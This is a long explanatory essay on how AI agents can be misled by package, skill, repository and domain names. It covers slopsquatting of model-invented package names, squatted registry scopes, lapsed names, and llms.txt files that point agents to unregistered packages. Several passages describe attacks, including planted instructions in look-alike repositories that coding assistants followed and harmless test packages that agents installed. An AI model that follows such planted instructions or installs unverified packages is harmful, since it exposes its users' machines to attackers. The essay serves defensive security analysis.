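An official-looking name can be misleading, as a case from June 2026 shows. ClawHub is a registry of plugins for AI agents such as OpenClaw and Claude, and its names look like npm's. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the registry's official scopes, @openclaw and @clawhub, that belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, ClawHub had not reserved these scopes to their owners for every package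 already published. It changed the registry after Manifold disclosed the problem.

The plugins were a risk even if they weren't malicious, because whoever controlled them could change the code later. On npm, only people with the scope holder's permission can publish under @openclaw/, so an agent that had learned npm's rules would have had good reason to trust these names. ClawHub used the same punctuation but didn't enforce the same rule on all its packages, and an agent couldn't have told the difference from the names alone.

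### What an agent can infer from a name

An agent therefore needs to know which registry it is dealing with before it can draw any conclusion from a prefix:

| Design | What the name alone shows | What the registry's data can add |
|---|---|---|
| npm, @foo/bar | The holder of the scope foo allowed it | Who maintains the package |
| crates.io, foo::bar | The owner of the crate foo allowed it | Who owns foo, and how active it is |
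| NuGet, Foo.Bar | Nothing certain | Whether the package has the holder's check mark |
| PyPI under PEP 752, foo-bar | Nothing certain | Whether anyone has reserved foo-, and whether this package belongs to a holder |

npm and crates.io put the information in the name, where it is hard to miss. A programmer in the 2024 thread who used PyPI, npm and NuGet had noticed npm's scopes immediately but never knew that NuGet had reserved prefixes. People easily overlook a small badge. An agent that queries the registry can read the equivalent data field every time, so NuGet's and PyPI's designs may work better for agents than they do for people.

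Under PEP 752, an agent would look at the package's entry in PyPI's data. If the "namespaces" field is empty, nobody has reserved a matching prefix, which is normal for most packages and no reason for suspicion. If the field lists a prefix, a second value is "true" when the package's owner holds the grant and "false" when the package is grandfathered. An agent could accept packages marked "true" and ask its user about those marked "false".

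Even when the answer is "true", an agent might learn only that a package belongs to whoever reserved google-cloud-, not that this is Google, because the standard makes it optional for a registry to name the holder. The agent would have to trust PyPI to have checked, under rules that PyPI has yet to publish. npm and crates.io don't check at all. The PromptMink attackers had an npm scope with Solana's name in it, and whoever owns the google crate will be able to publish google::storage. Proving who is behind a name requires other evidence, such as control of a domain.

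A package can belong to the right holder and still contain unsafe code. Lev decided against a check mark like NuGet's because users might take it as a security guarantee. A language model trained on thousands of web pages about "verified" accounts could make the same mistake.

Reserving a prefix is most useful to an agent when the agent gets a package name wrong. If Google has reserved the prefix google-cloud- and an agent invents a package name that begins with it, an attacker can't register that name, even if nobody predicted it, and the installation fails harmlessly. Companies could go further and set their installers to accept only packages under reserved prefixes whose holders they trust, as the later text of PEP 752 suggests.

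But the protection covers only names that start with the exact prefix. It wouldn't cover an invented name that began with googlecloud- or ended in -google-cloud, and PyPI's lookalike filter compares new names only with existing ones. It also can't help with the thousands of names that follow django- and similar conventions, where it's normal for a stranger to publish a new package.

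## What should happen to names that AI models invent?

Many names that AI models invent fall outside any reserved prefix, and often anyone can register them. Slopsquatting means registering a package name because AI models tend to invent it. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word in April 2025. The term combines "typosquatting" with "slop", an insult for AI output. Phantom squatting is the same practice with domain names.

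*The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) described slopsquatting as a new threat to the software supply chain. The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, notes which nonexistent packages it recommends, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. The model later recommends the same name to somebody else, who installs the package. The attack doesn't require the victim to mistype a name or the attacker to contact the victim.

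### How often models invent package names

*We have a package for you!* (2025), by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, is the usual baseline for how often models invent package names. Churilov (2026) summarises the study and repeats it with newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Spracklen's team had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

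In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and an AI model wrote the rest. Each model answered each prompt once. A few answers went missing, which left 199,840.

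The first versions of Churilov's paper overcounted invented names, partly because they relied on old lists of packages. For the November 2026 version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries, using two methods on two different days. Creation dates showed whether a package had already existed when the model mentioned it. The new version also excludes many correct import statements. Python programmers install opencv-python, for example, but write "import cv2" in their code, so a model that writes the same line hasn't made a mistake, even if no package is called cv2.

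With these corrections, the five models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2–3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model of the five, was no longer far behind the commercial ones. But the best result, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the 2024 tests.

These rates describe models working from memory. Churilov didn't test agents that can search the web or query a registry, and AI companies have released newer models since. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the rates too low.

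The rates also depend heavily on the question. The models Churilov tested invented 2.3–3.1% of the packages they named when answering Stack Overflow questions and 4.8–5.4% when answering the AI-written ones. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard programming test that mostly uses well-known libraries, and found almost no invented packages. They call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem". Someone who wants an obscure tool is much more likely to get a name that doesn't exist than someone who asks for help with a famous library.

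### The names that all five models invented

An attacker would prefer a name that many models invent, because one registration could then reach the users of several AI companies. Churilov found 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, that all five models in the study had invented. They make up less than 5% of the study's 2,282 different names but account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package.

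Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, and 81 are within two edits. A short invented name can be one letter away from a real one by chance, without being a typing error, because PyPI and npm hold about five million names between them. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned many of these names from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name.

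Outsiders can't register at least four of the 104 names, because those four are in npm scopes that belong to Ember, a tool for building websites. One of them, @ember/service, is a real part of Ember that comes inside a larger package. Churilov sent an earlier list, which included 18 npm names, to the security firm Socket, which judged that an outsider could register 12 of them.

PyPI's security team reported that its prohibited-name list and normalization rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Churilov's paper listed 109 Python names at the time, and the underlying data now contain 121. On either count, PyPI appears to have already blocked more than 60% of them, with rules that mostly predate the problem. PyPI didn't say which 41 were open, and Churilov hasn't recalculated the figure for the corrected list. But if PyPI's figure covered every name now on that list, outsiders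 could have registered at most 53 of the 104, or about half.

### Do attackers register them?

Churilov sent the list to PyPI and Socket privately on April 29, 2026, and accidentally published it the next day. It stayed online until November 7. The accident created a natural experiment. If publishing invented names attracts squatters, people should have registered the published names more often than the others.

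Churilov found no sign that publishing the invented names led people to register them. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%), including 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main comparison matched published names by frequency and length with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Allowing for chance, publication could have lowered the registration rate by as much as 6.9 percentage points or raised it by as much as 2.5.

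This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have noticed the list, since its archive had only 20 downloads. Determined attackers also didn't need it, because they could repeat the study for about $1,160 in model fees.

Most of the 25 registrations may have been innocent. npm removed one package for malware, and two others were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the remaining 22, which could be attacks, researchers' placeholders or ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that PyPI or npm had removed for malware before the study. Nobody has shown that the attackers behind those packages got the names from AI models.

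The number of victims is unknown. When someone downloads a package whose name models often invent, the registry can't tell whether a model suggested it. Larson said in The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025) that counting such installation attempts was difficult and "likely impossible" without more transparency.

### Invented web addresses

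The largest study of invented domains is *Phantom Squatting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small, cheap models from 2025. The models returned 2.1 million different web addresses, 37% of which did not work. Unit 42 designed the questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so ordinary users would probably see a lower rate.

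The dead addresses may have contained fewer than 90,000 domains that anyone could register, which is still a lot but well below the 250,000 or so that Unit 42 reports. In Unit 42's own breakdown, nearly 90% of the dead addresses were missing pages or subdomains under domains that somebody already held. Only about 87,600 addresses used an unregistered domain, too few to contain 250,000 different ones.

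Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. On March 8, 2026, both models invented addresses on a domain that suggested a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain 23 days later and used it to steal customers' card details. Someone registered another domain 51 days after the models produced it and offered a fake Android app there. Unit 42 puts its warning time at 18 to 51 days.

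But there is no evidence that these criminals got the names from a model, or that a model sent them any victims. The first attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build the site, but that doesn't show where the domain name came from. In a third case, criminals had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced the same name. People and models may simply produce the same plausible combinations of words. Unit 42's list can evidently predict some phishing sites, but its rate of false alarms is still unknown, because Unit 42 describes only a handful of cases and doesn't say how many domains on the list remained unregistered or went to honest owners.

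### Invented repositories and skills

Agents also invent names when they fetch code from GitHub, where each project's address includes its owner's account name. Users often remember only the project, so the agent has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the command to copy a named project, repeating each request 100 times. The models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025, probably because most of the 2025 projects were too recent to appear in their training data.

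In 27% of the requests for recent projects, the model named a nonexistent owner whose name anyone could have registered. An attacker could have predicted many of these names from the project's own name, without asking a model. Spira and colleagues registered one such name and, on their own machines, tested six coding assistants. The assistants fetched the wrong project and followed the instructions planted there in 20–65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of attack.

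Agents in Cursor, a coding tool, got 93.4% of addresses right when they searched the web before copying a project, but 99.1% wrong when they didn't. Whether they searched depended on both the model and the wording of the request, so users couldn't rely on them to do it.

The same team asked OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, to install 14 skills from ClawHub. In 127 of 140 attempts, it tried to use an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble, so this isn't a typical failure rate. But ClawHub contributed to the problem by giving each skill a title for people to read and a separate identifier for software, which can be very different. Even if a user copies the title exactly, the assistant may have no way to work out the identifier without searching.

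In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested skill names more broadly, with 15,000 prompts and 12 combinations of models and agents. Depending on the combination, 6.5% to 62.0% of the distinct names recommended didn't exist. These rates aren't comparable with Churilov's, which counts every mention of a name. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its results for the 12 combinations add up to about 18,300 invented names, but elsewhere it reports only 5,669 distinct ones, over 90% of which came from a single combination. The rates may include many names that a stricter check later found to be real.

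Web search helped much less here than in Spira's tests. When an agent looks up a project, it usually finds a page that shows the owner. But an invented skill name often just describes a task, so a search for it returns plenty of pages about that task. These pages show that the phrase means something, but not that anyone has published a skill under that name.

### How one invented name spread

A name can also keep spreading after a model invents it. In October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a project on GitHub. At least two included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist. The model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the skills, and one person translated them into Japanese. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the command was in 237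 GitHub projects by January 2026.

Eriksen, who works for the security firm Aikido, then registered the name to keep attackers from taking it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because security scanners and mirrors fetch every new package. Downloads of such packages usually then drop to zero, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, though five days of data isn't enough to rule out people typing the same command.

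Better models wouldn't have prevented this, since an agent that never invents package names can still follow a skill that contains an invented one. Tests like Churilov's would also miss the danger, because they count how often models invent a name, not how often people copy it.

### Why checking that a name exists isn't enough

The most common advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. This check stops helping once a squatter registers the invented name, because the package then exists.

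The check also fails when a name belongs to an unrelated project. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of tabula. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs the package tabula-py, but a model may suggest tabula. That package also exists, but it formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. No attacker is involved, but whoever controls the old package could publish a malicious update.

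In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tried to measure this problem with 300 Python prompts and two Llama models that people can run on their own machines. Their detector flagged 179 package names as invented or suspicious, and half of them already existed on PyPI. Among packages that models wrongly tell people to install, the share that already exist is probably lower, because the detector also read import statements. The name it flagged most often was pil, which accounted for 36 of the flags. Programmers who install Pillow, a popular image library, correctly write "import PIL". That line causes a mistake if an agent sees it and installs pil, a different package that has been dormant for years.

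A missing name doesn't prove a mistake either. An agent that looks up @ember/service on npm finds nothing, although the code that uses it is correct. Schipper checked 34 package names that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Only one was missing, and it was Schipper's own unpublished tool. But an early version of Schipper's script had mistaken the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three were registered.

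A name can be real in one namespace and invented in another. Yuan and colleagues found that 15% of the invented skill names in their study matched a package on PyPI or npm. So an agent has to check the right registry and then find out whether the package does what the user needs.

Details such as a package's age can help show whether it is a trap, but they aren't conclusive. Hillah and colleagues found that some of their test code used two PyPI packages that were less than six months old and listed no author. A simple existence check would have passed both. They might be traps or just new projects, and Hillah's team deliberately didn't say which.

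### Leave the names open, or block them?

One argument for leaving invented names open for registration is that confirmed attacks are rare. Churilov found one package with malware among 2,282 names in six months. Another is that models tend to invent names an honest developer might choose, so if PyPI blocked every plausible name, it would run out of good ones even faster.

But a single malicious package can do a lot of damage if several popular models recommend it. How much a registry should block depends mainly on the length of the list:

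| List | Names | Registrations in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Names that all five models invented in 2026 | 104 | 1 |
| Names that at least one of the five invented | 2,282 | 25 |
| Names that the 16 models invented in 2024 | 205,474 | About 2,250, if the 2026 rate applied |

Blocking the 104 names would take little work, since one person could read the list in an afternoon, and it would have affected only one registration in six months. In Churilov's tests, these names accounted for 42% of the mentions of invented packages. The benefit would be smaller than that figure suggests, because PyPI and npm have already closed many of the names.

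The 2024 list is about two thousand times as long. It has more names than PyPI gained new projects in 2025, though it also covers npm. If people tried to register 1.1% of the names every six months, the two registries would turn away about 4,500 packages a year. Many would come from honest developers who might ask for an exception, and PyPI's staff handled only a little over 500 name requests in 2025. The 4,500 figure may be too high, since developers may find the names that weaker models invented less attractive, but in that case blocking them would also achieve less. About 81% of the names were each invented by only one of the 16 models, which are all now more than two years old.

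A short list can still miss many invented names. Yuan and colleagues estimate that an attacker who registered the 500 most common invented skill names would catch 57% of the invented recommendations in one of their experiments, so a registry that blocked those names would prevent the same share. But the experiment asked each model every question ten times, which made the same names recur. With more varied questions, 500 names would probably cover less. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reserving common names can help but can't replace looking up each skill in a trusted index.

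Any blocklist also needs careful checking and regular updates. Churilov's first list included 26 names that had come only from correct import statements, so they had not appeared in any model's install instructions. New models will invent different names, and old entries will stop being useful. A registry could test the current models once or twice a year and release a name when none of them still produces it.

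For the longer lists, a registry could watch the names without blocking them. When somebody registers a listed name, a reviewer would check the package before anyone could install it. The workload would then depend on how many listed names are registered, not on the length of the list. Churilov's 2,282 names would need about one review a week across PyPI and npm. crates.io's two reviewers already handle about ten a week. The 2024 list would need about 12 reviews a day.

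If a registry only watches a name, a squatter can pass the review with harmless code and add malware in a later version. Blocking the name prevents this, which is a good reason to block the few names that every major model invents and only watch the rest.

### Placeholders

Somebody can also register an invented name before an attacker does, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. Earlier, a security researcher named Lanyado registered huggingface-cli as a harmless package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Aikido. Alibaba had copied the invented installation command into the instructions for one of its projects.

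As these two cases show, the main advantage of placeholders is that they produce a download count. A registry that blocks a name could count failed requests instead, but outside researchers can't see those. A placeholder with 30,000 downloads is strong evidence that the name is dangerous.

For everyday protection, though, a block is better. If an agent tries to install a blocked name, the installation fails and the agent can look for the right package. An empty placeholder installs successfully, so the agent may notice the problem only when the program doesn't run, and any tool that checks whether the package exists will approve it. Users also have to trust whoever holds the placeholder. That person could sell the account, lose the password or change their mind, and thousands of machines might then install whatever that person or the next holder publishes.

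In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum, a volunteer described registering names on PyPI to protect a family of AI tools. One participant replied that AI mistakes weren't PyPI's responsibility. Another suggested asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names, so that the volunteer wouldn't have to register them. The second reply makes more sense because PyPI can do the job better than volunteers can. Its policy also treats empty packages as squatting, so volunteers who create hundreds of them are breaking a rule.

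npm's own placeholders avoid the problem of trust, because npm controls them. It puts one in place after it removes malware. Thirteen of the names that Churilov's models suggested already had such a placeholder, so an agent that tried to install them would have received a harmless package from npm.

### Pointing to the right package

A registry could go further and send anyone who asks for an invented name to the package they probably wanted. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub and ClawHub could register likely mistaken names in advance and redirect them to the original.

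Matching an invented name to the intended entry would work well where the registry already has the data to do it. ClawHub stores each skill's title and identifier in the same record, so it could accept either one. Titles aren't unique, so when two skills share one, ClawHub should show both and let the user choose.

In other cases, the registry would often have to guess which package the user meant. A programmer who asks for react-codeshift might want jscodeshift or react-codemod, depending on the task. The closest spelling isn't a reliable guide, because an invented name can be one letter away from a package that does something else. A wrong redirect would install code that the user never asked for, with the registry's apparent approval. Even a correct redirect would help the invented name spread, because once the name worked, people would use it in tutorials and skills, and future models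 would learn it from those.

Registries could get most of the benefit of redirecting an invented name by refusing it and suggesting alternatives in the error message. A person or agent could then compare the candidates before installing anything. This doesn't solve the problem for names like tabula, which already belong to somebody. PyPI can't redirect those names without taking them from their owners, and keeping a name for an old package with an unfashionable purpose isn't squatting.

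Spira and colleagues also suggest that GitHub could require every project to have a unique name across all accounts. That would stop impostors from using a popular project's name under a different account, but it would give GitHub a flat namespace like PyPI's. GitHub doesn't consider the current system flawed, and told the researchers that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior".

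### Sharing lists privately

Somebody has to find the invented names before a registry can block or watch them, and researchers are well placed to do this. Churilov, for example, reported a list of invented names to PyPI, whose security team compared it with its own rules and reported how many names were still open. Churilov couldn't do the same with npm, because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support site sent researchers to a bug bounty programme that wasn't suitable for a list of names.

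Churilov accidentally published a private list of invented names and took almost three months to notice. A copy that somebody else made is still online. Registries should therefore act on such lists quickly and not rely on their staying secret. Researchers still have no good reason to publish names that anyone can register, since they can describe their methods and totals without them. Once a registry has blocked a name, it can safely tell developers, who otherwise find out only when an upload fails.

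### What about domains?

Blocking is much harder for domains. PyPI can prohibit a name with one entry in its list, but each domain ending has its own registry, and a squatter can take the same words under another ending. If Unit 42's total is right, the 913 brands would have to register about 270 domains each to claim every invented one, and then pay to renew them. A brand could sensibly register only the few that several models produce repeatedly.

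Watching for registrations of invented domains is more practical. Unit 42 detected the fake postal marketplace on the day somebody registered its domain, and the site with the fake Android app within hours. A security company can block such a site for its own customers immediately, while the brand's owner prepares a complaint under the UDRP. To protect everyone else, Unit 42 would have to share its list of invented addresses with registrars and browser makers. The list would still miss addresses that contain no brand, such as one for a generic staff benefits portal, because Unit 42 asked its models only about particular companies.

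## What should happen to a name when its owner leaves?

A lapsed name, which its holder has deleted or stopped paying for, already has users, whereas a squatter who registers an invented name has to wait for a model to produce it. Tutorials, scripts and dependency files still contain the lapsed name, and often nobody updates them when the holder leaves. Whoever registers the name next receives the lookups that come from them, along with the trust that the previous holder earned.

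An AI agent may not notice that a name's owner has changed, because it may have learned the name from training text written when a reputable project still owned it.

### How a domain changes hands

Suppose Quillmere, the imaginary insurer with the staff benefits site, merges with a rival and stops using quillmere.com. ICANN's rules require the registrar to send two reminders before the domain expires and one afterwards. If nobody pays, a .com name usually goes through four stages:

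1. Grace period (up to 45 days). The registrar typically replaces the site with a page of advertisements, but Quillmere can still renew.
2. Redemption period (30 days). The registrar has deleted the registration and the domain no longer works. Only Quillmere can recover it, for an extra fee.
3. Pending deletion (5 days). Nobody can recover or register the domain.
4. Release. Anyone can register it, and specialist companies run programs that try to do so within seconds.

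Many registrars auction an expired domain during the grace period and transfer it directly to the winner. The domain then never enters redemption, and its public record keeps the original creation date.

The new holder can rebuild benefits.quillmere.com, the address printed in old staff handbooks. It also receives email sent to former employees, including password-reset messages for any account that still uses those addresses. If Quillmere once published Java code under com.quillmere, the new holder could also pass Maven Central's domain check. If the merged company has given up the Quillmere trademark, it may have no basis for a UDRP complaint.

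### How a deleted package comes back

pingdomv3 was a PyPI package for working with Pingdom, a service that monitors websites. In 2024 its developer abandoned the project and deleted it. Another user registered the name and uploaded a harmless version with a higher number. A later version downloaded and ran outside code, but only on machines that looked like build servers. To anyone who upgraded automatically, it was an ordinary update.

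The security firm JFrog, which reported the case, counted about 22,000 deleted PyPI projects whose names an attacker could take in the same way. It left out projects that had been both short-lived and little used.

The three registries have different rules on deletion and reuse:

| | When an owner can delete a package | When a stranger can take the name |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it; later only if it also has one owner and few downloads | After 24 hours |
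| PyPI | At any time | Immediately |
| crates.io | Within 72 hours; later only if it has one owner, few downloads and no other crate depends on it | After 24 hours |

npm and crates.io mainly protect users by making it hard to delete a package that people still use. PyPI has no such limit. Woodruff and Challande's withdrawn proposal would have restricted most deletions there to the first 72 hours. None of this affects packages that their owners have abandoned but not deleted, which keep their names unless the registry agrees to a transfer.

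npm never allows the same version number twice under one name, and PyPI never accepts the same file name twice. A project that insists on an old version will therefore usually get an error instead of a stranger's code. But an agent that runs "pip install" with only a name normally gets the newest version, which is the one the new owner controls.

### Domains behind package accounts

In January 2024 the security firm Oversecured published MavenGate, an analysis of 33,938 domains on which Maven names are based. It found that 6,170, or 18%, had expired or were for sale. They included the domains behind net.jpountz.lz4, which compresses data, and com.opencsv, which reads CSV files. A buyer could try to claim the matching Maven name and publish a new version. Nobody can alter versions that Maven Central has already published, so the danger is to projects that ask for the latest version.

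The 18% is a share of domains, not of packages that an attacker could have taken over. A domain that is for sale still has an owner, and a buyer would also need Sonatype to grant access to the Maven name. Sonatype responded by disabling accounts tied to expired domains and tightening its verification, but it hasn't announced continuous monitoring.

PyPI doesn't base package names on domains, but its users recover their accounts by email. In 2022 an attacker registered the expired domain behind a developer's email address, reset the developer's PyPI password and published a version of the package ctx that stole credentials.

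Since 2025 PyPI has checked every day whether the domains behind its users' email addresses have expired. When one does, PyPI marks the address as unverified and stops trusting it for account recovery. It marked about 1,800 addresses this way in the first few months. It may have prevented fewer attacks than that, because many of the domains may never have attracted a criminal and many accounts also require a second proof of identity at login. But the check takes little effort, and an honest developer only has to confirm another address. Its main gap is that PyPI looks for domains entering redemption, so it could miss one that a registrar auctions beforehand.

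### Reused account names

When a GitHub user changes their account name, GitHub redirects the old project addresses to the new ones, but it also lets anyone claim the old account name. If a stranger claims it and creates a project with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the old address leads to the stranger's code. In 2022 the security firm Checkmarx found thousands of Go and Swift packages that were vulnerable to this.

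Go's public mirror reduces the risk because it keeps copies of versions it has already served. Swift's package manager downloads directly from the project's address and records a fingerprint of each version on the user's machine, so it can detect if that version later changes. The fingerprint doesn't protect first-time users, including any agent that starts each task on a fresh machine.

GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner and project name if people copied the project more than 100 times in the week before the account was renamed. This protects popular projects, but not a rarely copied one that old documentation still recommends.

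Hugging Face also puts an owner's name in front of each model's name. In 2025 Unit 42 showed that strangers could register the names of deleted accounts and upload models at the old addresses. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed some of the deleted accounts' models. Unit 42 claimed one of the names, uploaded a model containing code Unit 42 had written, and gained access to the environment where Google's service ran it. Google then began scanning for models whose original owners had disappeared.

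### The llms.txt study

Companies also publish unclaimed names in their instructions for agents. An llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a website, written for AI models and agents. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, found 584,107 of these files in its July 2026 crawl, two thirds of them produced by plugins (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*). For a software product, the file often includes installation commands.

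Alon Hertz, a researcher at the security firm Pandex, searched llms.txt files for commands that pointed to names anyone could claim. Hertz started with about 15,000 companies, including defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies, and found the files on 6,214 working domains. News accounts put the number of files at either 8,265 or 8,565. In 120 of them, each on a different site, Hertz found references to unregistered packages or domains. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that the 120 files contained 227 installation commands.

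About 2% of the domains had a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives the total as 237 references. These included package names across six registries, including npm, PyPI and crates.io, as well as expired domains and abandoned addresses at hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. Some packages had moved or disappeared, while others had never existed or were misspelled. The total combines all of these, so it doesn't show how many names had lapsed.

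Hertz then registered some of the package names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's network, and another Fortune 500 company followed within the hour (三村, 2026, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*). TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds that a few dozen more reports came in afterwards.

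Security scanners can inflate download counts, but Hertz's packages also recorded which program had started the installation. Heaton reports that these programs were Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. This is much better evidence than download counts that agents ran the commands, but it doesn't show whether a person had asked for the package or approved it. Outsiders can't check which companies were involved, because Hertz withheld their names while the companies fixed the problem.

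In a separate test, Hertz tried five model set-ups and two command-line agents. Some agents, given only a vendor's name and a task, found the vendor's documentation and installed an unregistered package that it recommended.

Someone had already exploited one such mistake. Clerk, which provides log-in services, referred to one of its tools by its command name in its documentation for agents. Programmers can run such a tool with npx, a program that comes with npm and looks for an npm package with the command's name if it doesn't find the command on the machine. Clerk's tool was in the package @clerk/eslint-plugin, but a stranger had registered a separate package under the command's name, and that package sent information about the user's machine to an outside server. After Hertz reported this, Clerk changed its instructions to name the right package, as 三村 describes.

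Most llms.txt files probably pose little danger, because almost nothing reads them. *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, found that 97% of the files on its customers' sites received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made about a fifth of the requests to the remaining files, which numbered roughly 1,150, and Claude Code made the second most requests among those tools. A coding agent is much more likely to read a software company's installation guide than a restaurant's llms.txt file, so Ahrefs' average may understate the risk at the companies Hertz studied.

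TechRadar suggests that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating it as executable instructions, but doubts that agents will change soon. A company could also run a daily automated check that each package and domain in its documentation still belongs to the expected owner. Few companies seem to do anything similar. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 110 hosting-industry domains with llms.txt files and found none with a control that would detect a change to the file. Such a control would still miss a lapsed name, because the name's owner can change while the file stays the same.

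Some holders of unused domains already advertise them to AI agents through llms.txt files. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that about 2.5% of the files it examined were advertisements of this kind from parked domains, which have no real website and are often for sale.

### Which reuse rule costs least?

If a registry never reuses a name, even someone following a ten-year-old tutorial is safe from a new owner. Retiring the 22,000 package names that JFrog counted would remove the equivalent of only about 2.4% of the names now in use on PyPI. But some of the retired names would probably be short and useful, and the total number retired would keep growing.

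Retiring domains would be much more wasteful, because companies close or change their names all the time, and many of the words they leave behind are useful to somebody else. Retirement also wouldn't help when a holder sells a domain instead of letting it lapse. For example, polyfill.io supplied code that helped older browsers display modern websites. A new company took over the domain, and in June 2024 the domain served malicious code to more than 100,000 sites. On July 2, after public warnings, 384,773 hosts still had polyfill.io in their pages, according to webhosting.today.

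That figure is also a reason to doubt short holding periods. If hundreds of thousands of hosts kept a reference to a domain known to be dangerous, few people will correct their instructions within the 24 hours that npm and crates.io allow. A day gives an owner time to reverse a mistake but does little for everyone else. An expired domain stops working for 30 days, which is more useful because customers may complain and prompt the holder to renew. Even a year might be too short for old web pages and for models that learned from them.

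A placeholder prevents a stranger from registering the name and can include an explanation of what happened to the project. On PyPI, an owner who wants to leave can archive a project instead of deleting it. The files remain available, and the project's page is marked as unmaintained. Archiving is better than deletion for most departing developers, but they have to choose it. If the files must be removed, the registry can block the name and return an explanation.

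Rechecking ownership takes no names out of circulation, and PyPI has shown that one registry can do it daily for all its users. Maven Central could do the same, but after a merger, a company may let an old domain go and still publish under the old Maven name, because changing it would break other people's projects. A failed check should therefore pause new versions until the maintainer provides other proof of ownership, and should not affect existing versions.

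Warnings about a new owner would also take no names out of use, and could cover some sales that expiry checks miss. But developers often hand over projects for good reasons, and people would soon learn to ignore a warning about every handover. An agent could apply a stricter rule, such as keeping the old version until its user has approved the new owner. The warning would still depend on the registry's records, which stay the same if someone sells an account along with its password.

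For packages, a good compromise would be to retire names that people still look up and release the rest. GitHub already does something similar, but it considers only one week of activity, which is a poor measure of how many old references survive. A registry could block a deleted name, count the failed requests for it, and release it only when they have almost stopped. It would have to ignore requests from automated mirrors and scanners, or some names would never become available. This would free the many unused names without letting strangers take over names that many people still look up.

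### What an agent can check today

An agent doesn't have to wait for new rules, because public records already contain several signs that a name has changed hands:

- Domain records. The public lookup service RDAP usually gives a domain's creation date, expiry date and status, including whether it is in redemption.
- Release dates. When an owner deletes a PyPI project and a stranger reuses the name, the visible history begins with the stranger's first upload.
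- Publishers. npm records which account published each version, so an agent can see if a new account has taken over after years of silence.
- Account numbers. GitHub gives every account a permanent number and a creation date, which show when a familiar account name belongs to somebody new.
- Fingerprints. If a project has a lockfile, a list of exact versions and their fingerprints, the installer can reject a file that doesn't match.

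An agent can also compare dates. If a tutorial from 2021 recommends a package whose first release was in 2026, the author probably meant something else. The same test works for a domain registered after the page linking to it was written. The test would sometimes raise a false alarm, for example when a company publishes its documentation before its software. Many llms.txt files have no date, so the agent would need an archived copy to find out how old an instruction is.

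None of these signs is reliable if the previous owner cooperates. The buyer of a domain usually keeps its creation date, and the buyer of a package account keeps its release history. polyfill.io was an old domain that had served legitimate code for years when it began to serve malicious code.

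## Can a name prove who stands behind it?

A package's age and release history don't show who controls it today. Registries have therefore turned to cryptographic evidence, which people often take to support three separate claims:

- Control: a particular party holds the name.
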